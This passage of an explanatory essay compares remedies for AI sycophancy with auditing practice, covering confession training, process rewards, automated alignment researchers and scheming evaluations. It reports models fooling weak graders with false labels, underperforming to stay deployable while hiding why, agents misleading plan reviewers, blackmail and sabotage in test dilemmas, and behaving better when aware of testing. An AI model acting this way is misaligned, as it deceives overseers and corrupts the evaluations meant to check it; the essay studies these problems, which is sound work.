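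With this method, called rate matching, both models followed unfamiliar kinds of hints less often and mostly kept mentioning them, except that gpt-oss-20b mentioned the kind of hint used in training less often than before. The models got at most about a quarter of the test questions right, so some of the apparent switches were probably guesses unrelated to the hint.

A developer could use rate matching without an opinion-free prompt by comparing prompts from users with opposite views and bringing the two rates closer together, much as auditing researchers compare trusting and skeptical managers. But rate matching takes far more computation for each example, because the AI researchers sampled 128 responses to every version of a question.

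### A separate report rewarded for honesty

Auditors are supposed to document disagreement with a final conclusion, but they may expect a bad appraisal if they do. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove a similar deterrent for an AI model. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second report, called a confession, after its main answer.

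1. The model answers the user, and the usual graders score the answer for correctness, style, safety and other qualities.
2. A new message asks for a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgments.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness.
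4. That score affects only the training of the confession. An admission can't lower the reward for the main answer, and a denial can't raise it.

A model that cheats can keep the reward for cheating and earn a second reward for admitting it. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without getting the counts right, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

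OpenAI used tasks of this kind to test what happens when the grader is weak. The grader, a model that was bad at counting, judged both the letters and the confessions. The model in training learned to fool the grader with false labels, so the grader caught fewer bad letters. But the confessions became more accurate, and the model in training eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this by comparing how hard it is to lie and to tell the truth. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so that tricking the grader earns more reward on average. In the confession, a denial might again fool the judge half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated. If the judge accepts an honest admission more than half the time, admitting the cheating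 earns more reward on average than denying it.

The argument holds only if the judge catches false denials fairly often. If a model could fool the judge 95% of the time by writing "I found no problems," honesty would be the better strategy only if the judge accepted admissions even more often. The argument is most likely to fail on work where a judge can't tell whether there was a problem, which is also where a developer most needs the confession.

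On tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of responses. That percentage counts all responses, including those with nothing to confess, so if the model had broken its instructions in 20% of them, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI says most of these failures came from real confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

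In a later training run, confessions improved on most tests but seemed to get worse on one where a high score would stop the model's deployment. The model often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to keep its score low enough to be deployed. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the report's questions honestly but never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

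That limitation matters for sycophancy because a model that has read the evidence in the light of a user's opinion may not recognize that it has anything to confess, just as auditors seem unaware that they distort evidence. When the researchers tested how well a monitor could detect the influence of a hint or bias, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought.

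Confessions resemble a second check on the work, but the same model writes both the main answer and the confession, whereas a second auditor would look at the work independently. The model also isn't penalized for what it confesses, a protection that few audit firms could offer their staff. A firm that learned of a skipped test would have to act on it, and staff would soon notice that admissions had consequences. OpenAI would have the same problem if it began to use confessions to penalize the main answers.

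A model that learns to confess in one setting may also confess in others. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models became more likely to admit hidden objectives when questioned, even when they were pressured in the prompt to conceal them.

### Rewarding sound steps

Like process accountability for auditors, a process reward evaluates the steps of a solution instead of its conclusion. In the earlier trigonometry problem, a model invented an intermediate value to reach the answer in a hint. A grader who checked only the final answer would reward the model whenever the hint was right, but one who checked each line would mark down the invented value whether or not the hint was right.

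This works best when each step has a definite answer. In the retailer's case, a grader can check whether the new supply contract covers a third of purchases. But the grader must use judgment to decide whether that is enough to explain the higher margin, so the grader's own opinion can again affect the score. The grader also can't mark a step the model never took, such as looking at the stock count.

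Scoring a model's reasoning creates a further problem, because developers also use the chain of thought to find out what the model is doing. If a grader penalizes steps that mention a user's preference, a model can improve its score by leaving the preference out of its reasoning while still following it. Imran and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding outcomes and leaving the reasoning unscored. But they also cite work by Drori and colleagues (2025) showing that training on outputs alone can still push a model's reasoning toward a form that merely looks safe.

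As a possible compromise, Imran and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for mentioning a hint as well as for resisting it, though they did not test this. Auditing has a similar rule that contrary evidence belongs in the file.

### Tasks that a program can check

A short program that counted words would have caught the false "(12)" labels that OpenAI's judge accepted. A proof checker is a similar program for mathematics. Someone states a theorem in a formal language, and the model writes a proof in that language. The checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a confident tone or a professor's endorsement has no effect.

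These tasks resemble the structured audit tasks in which Duh and colleagues expected less conformity, but they leave much less to judgment. Even when testing purchasing controls, an auditor has to decide whether a director's explanation is good enough, whereas the proof checker determines whether a proof is valid.

Checking proofs with a program leaves other decisions open. Someone has to choose the problem, and a model could favor one that will impress its user over one that matters more. The formal statement may also be easier to prove than the one people had in mind. Suppose a conjecture is about all whole numbers, but the formal version mistakenly covers only even ones. The program will correctly accept a proof of the formal version, but a summary, which the program doesn't check, may then wrongly present this as a proof of the conjecture.

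Software tests leave a larger gap between passing and solving the task because they check only the cases they contain. A model that has access to the five lists used to test a sorting program can pass by hard-coding the five sorted lists instead of writing code that sorts.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe AI agents that invented training methods to reduce bad behavior in small models. Software computed the agents' scores, though AI judges did part of the scoring. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%.

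In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent reran the same method to try to get a better score by chance, much like an auditor who keeps drawing new samples until one contains no errors. In ten cases the agent imitated the format of the test in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan (some attempts combined these tactics). Of the three tactics, only rerunning the method ever worked. Automatic scoring did not stop agents from trying to please the reviewer of their written proposals, which was the human-like part of the system.

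### What the automated researchers found

Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes.

To reduce sycophancy, the agents worked on Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. Almost all their methods (98%) trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach closely related to consistency training. The best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, in which a user keeps pressing a false claim over several turns. This is better evidence that the method reduces sycophancy than a higher score on the tests the agents were working to improve on.

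The gains on sycophancy were still modest. In two comparisons that tested parts of the system, the complete version closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because they kept the best of about 150 noisy scores, while the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

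The training may also have had side effects. After training with the winning method for each of the ten problems, the models scored lower on following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the test could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 points. A model could look less sycophantic because it pays less attention to what users ask, so the effect on instruction following deserves a larger test.

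Automated research can itself produce work that pleases a reviewer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such research could lead people to believe a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

### Teaching reasons and character

Kindy and Udeh advised audit reviewers to explain why an issue matters, so that preparers learn more than the reviewer's preference. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested a similar idea on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Amounts of training text are given in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

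| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude acts well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Claude acts well and explains its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples of good behavior helped only a little until they included good reasons. The advice examples worked as well as a set 28 times larger, even though the user faced the dilemma, not Claude. Their quality mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

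The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on written principles first can change what it learns from later training. Two models with identical later training adopted different values because they had first been trained on different principles.

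None of these dilemmas tests whether a model flatters its user, so their relevance to sycophancy is indirect. The most similar remedy in auditing is Zhou's exercise in which auditors thought about why they liked their work. That exercise took minutes and drew on motives the auditors already had, whereas this training is meant to create lasting motives.

The main uncertainty is whether the lessons carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the model's behavior in separate audits, where the advice examples worked better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. The researchers also say they lack systematic evidence of how their methods will work on larger models, and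 that the methods may become less effective as models grow more capable.

### When a better score is ambiguous

A remedy can lower the measured rate of misconduct by making a model better or by teaching it what the test rewards. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it doesn't notice a test and never when it does. If it recognizes 10% of tests, its measured rate is 18%. If training raises the share of tests it recognizes to 90%, the measured rate falls to 2%, although its behavior with ordinary users hasn't changed.

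OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports an improvement that may partly reflect a model shaping its behavior to please its reviewers. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to read and reason about principles against deception before acting. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate at which it deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. In conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, the deception rate fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%.

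The two measures use different methods, so the gap between them proves little by itself. But the model also became more aware of being tested. It misbehaved more when the researchers removed remarks about testing from its reasoning and less when they inserted such remarks, so at least some of its good behavior depended on that awareness.

New tests only partly solve this problem, since a model may recognize even an unfamiliar test as a test. In a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues also rejected any training method that made the model more aware of being evaluated. This check can detect only the awareness that a model shows.

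Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehavior may change only what a model believes its grader rewards. Their grader gap checks this more directly by measuring whether the model's behavior follows those beliefs. A developer could measure the gap before and after consistency training, confessions or training on reasons. If the model became less sycophantic but still changed its answers whenever it believed the grader wanted something else, the remedy would have taught it a new preference to satisfy.
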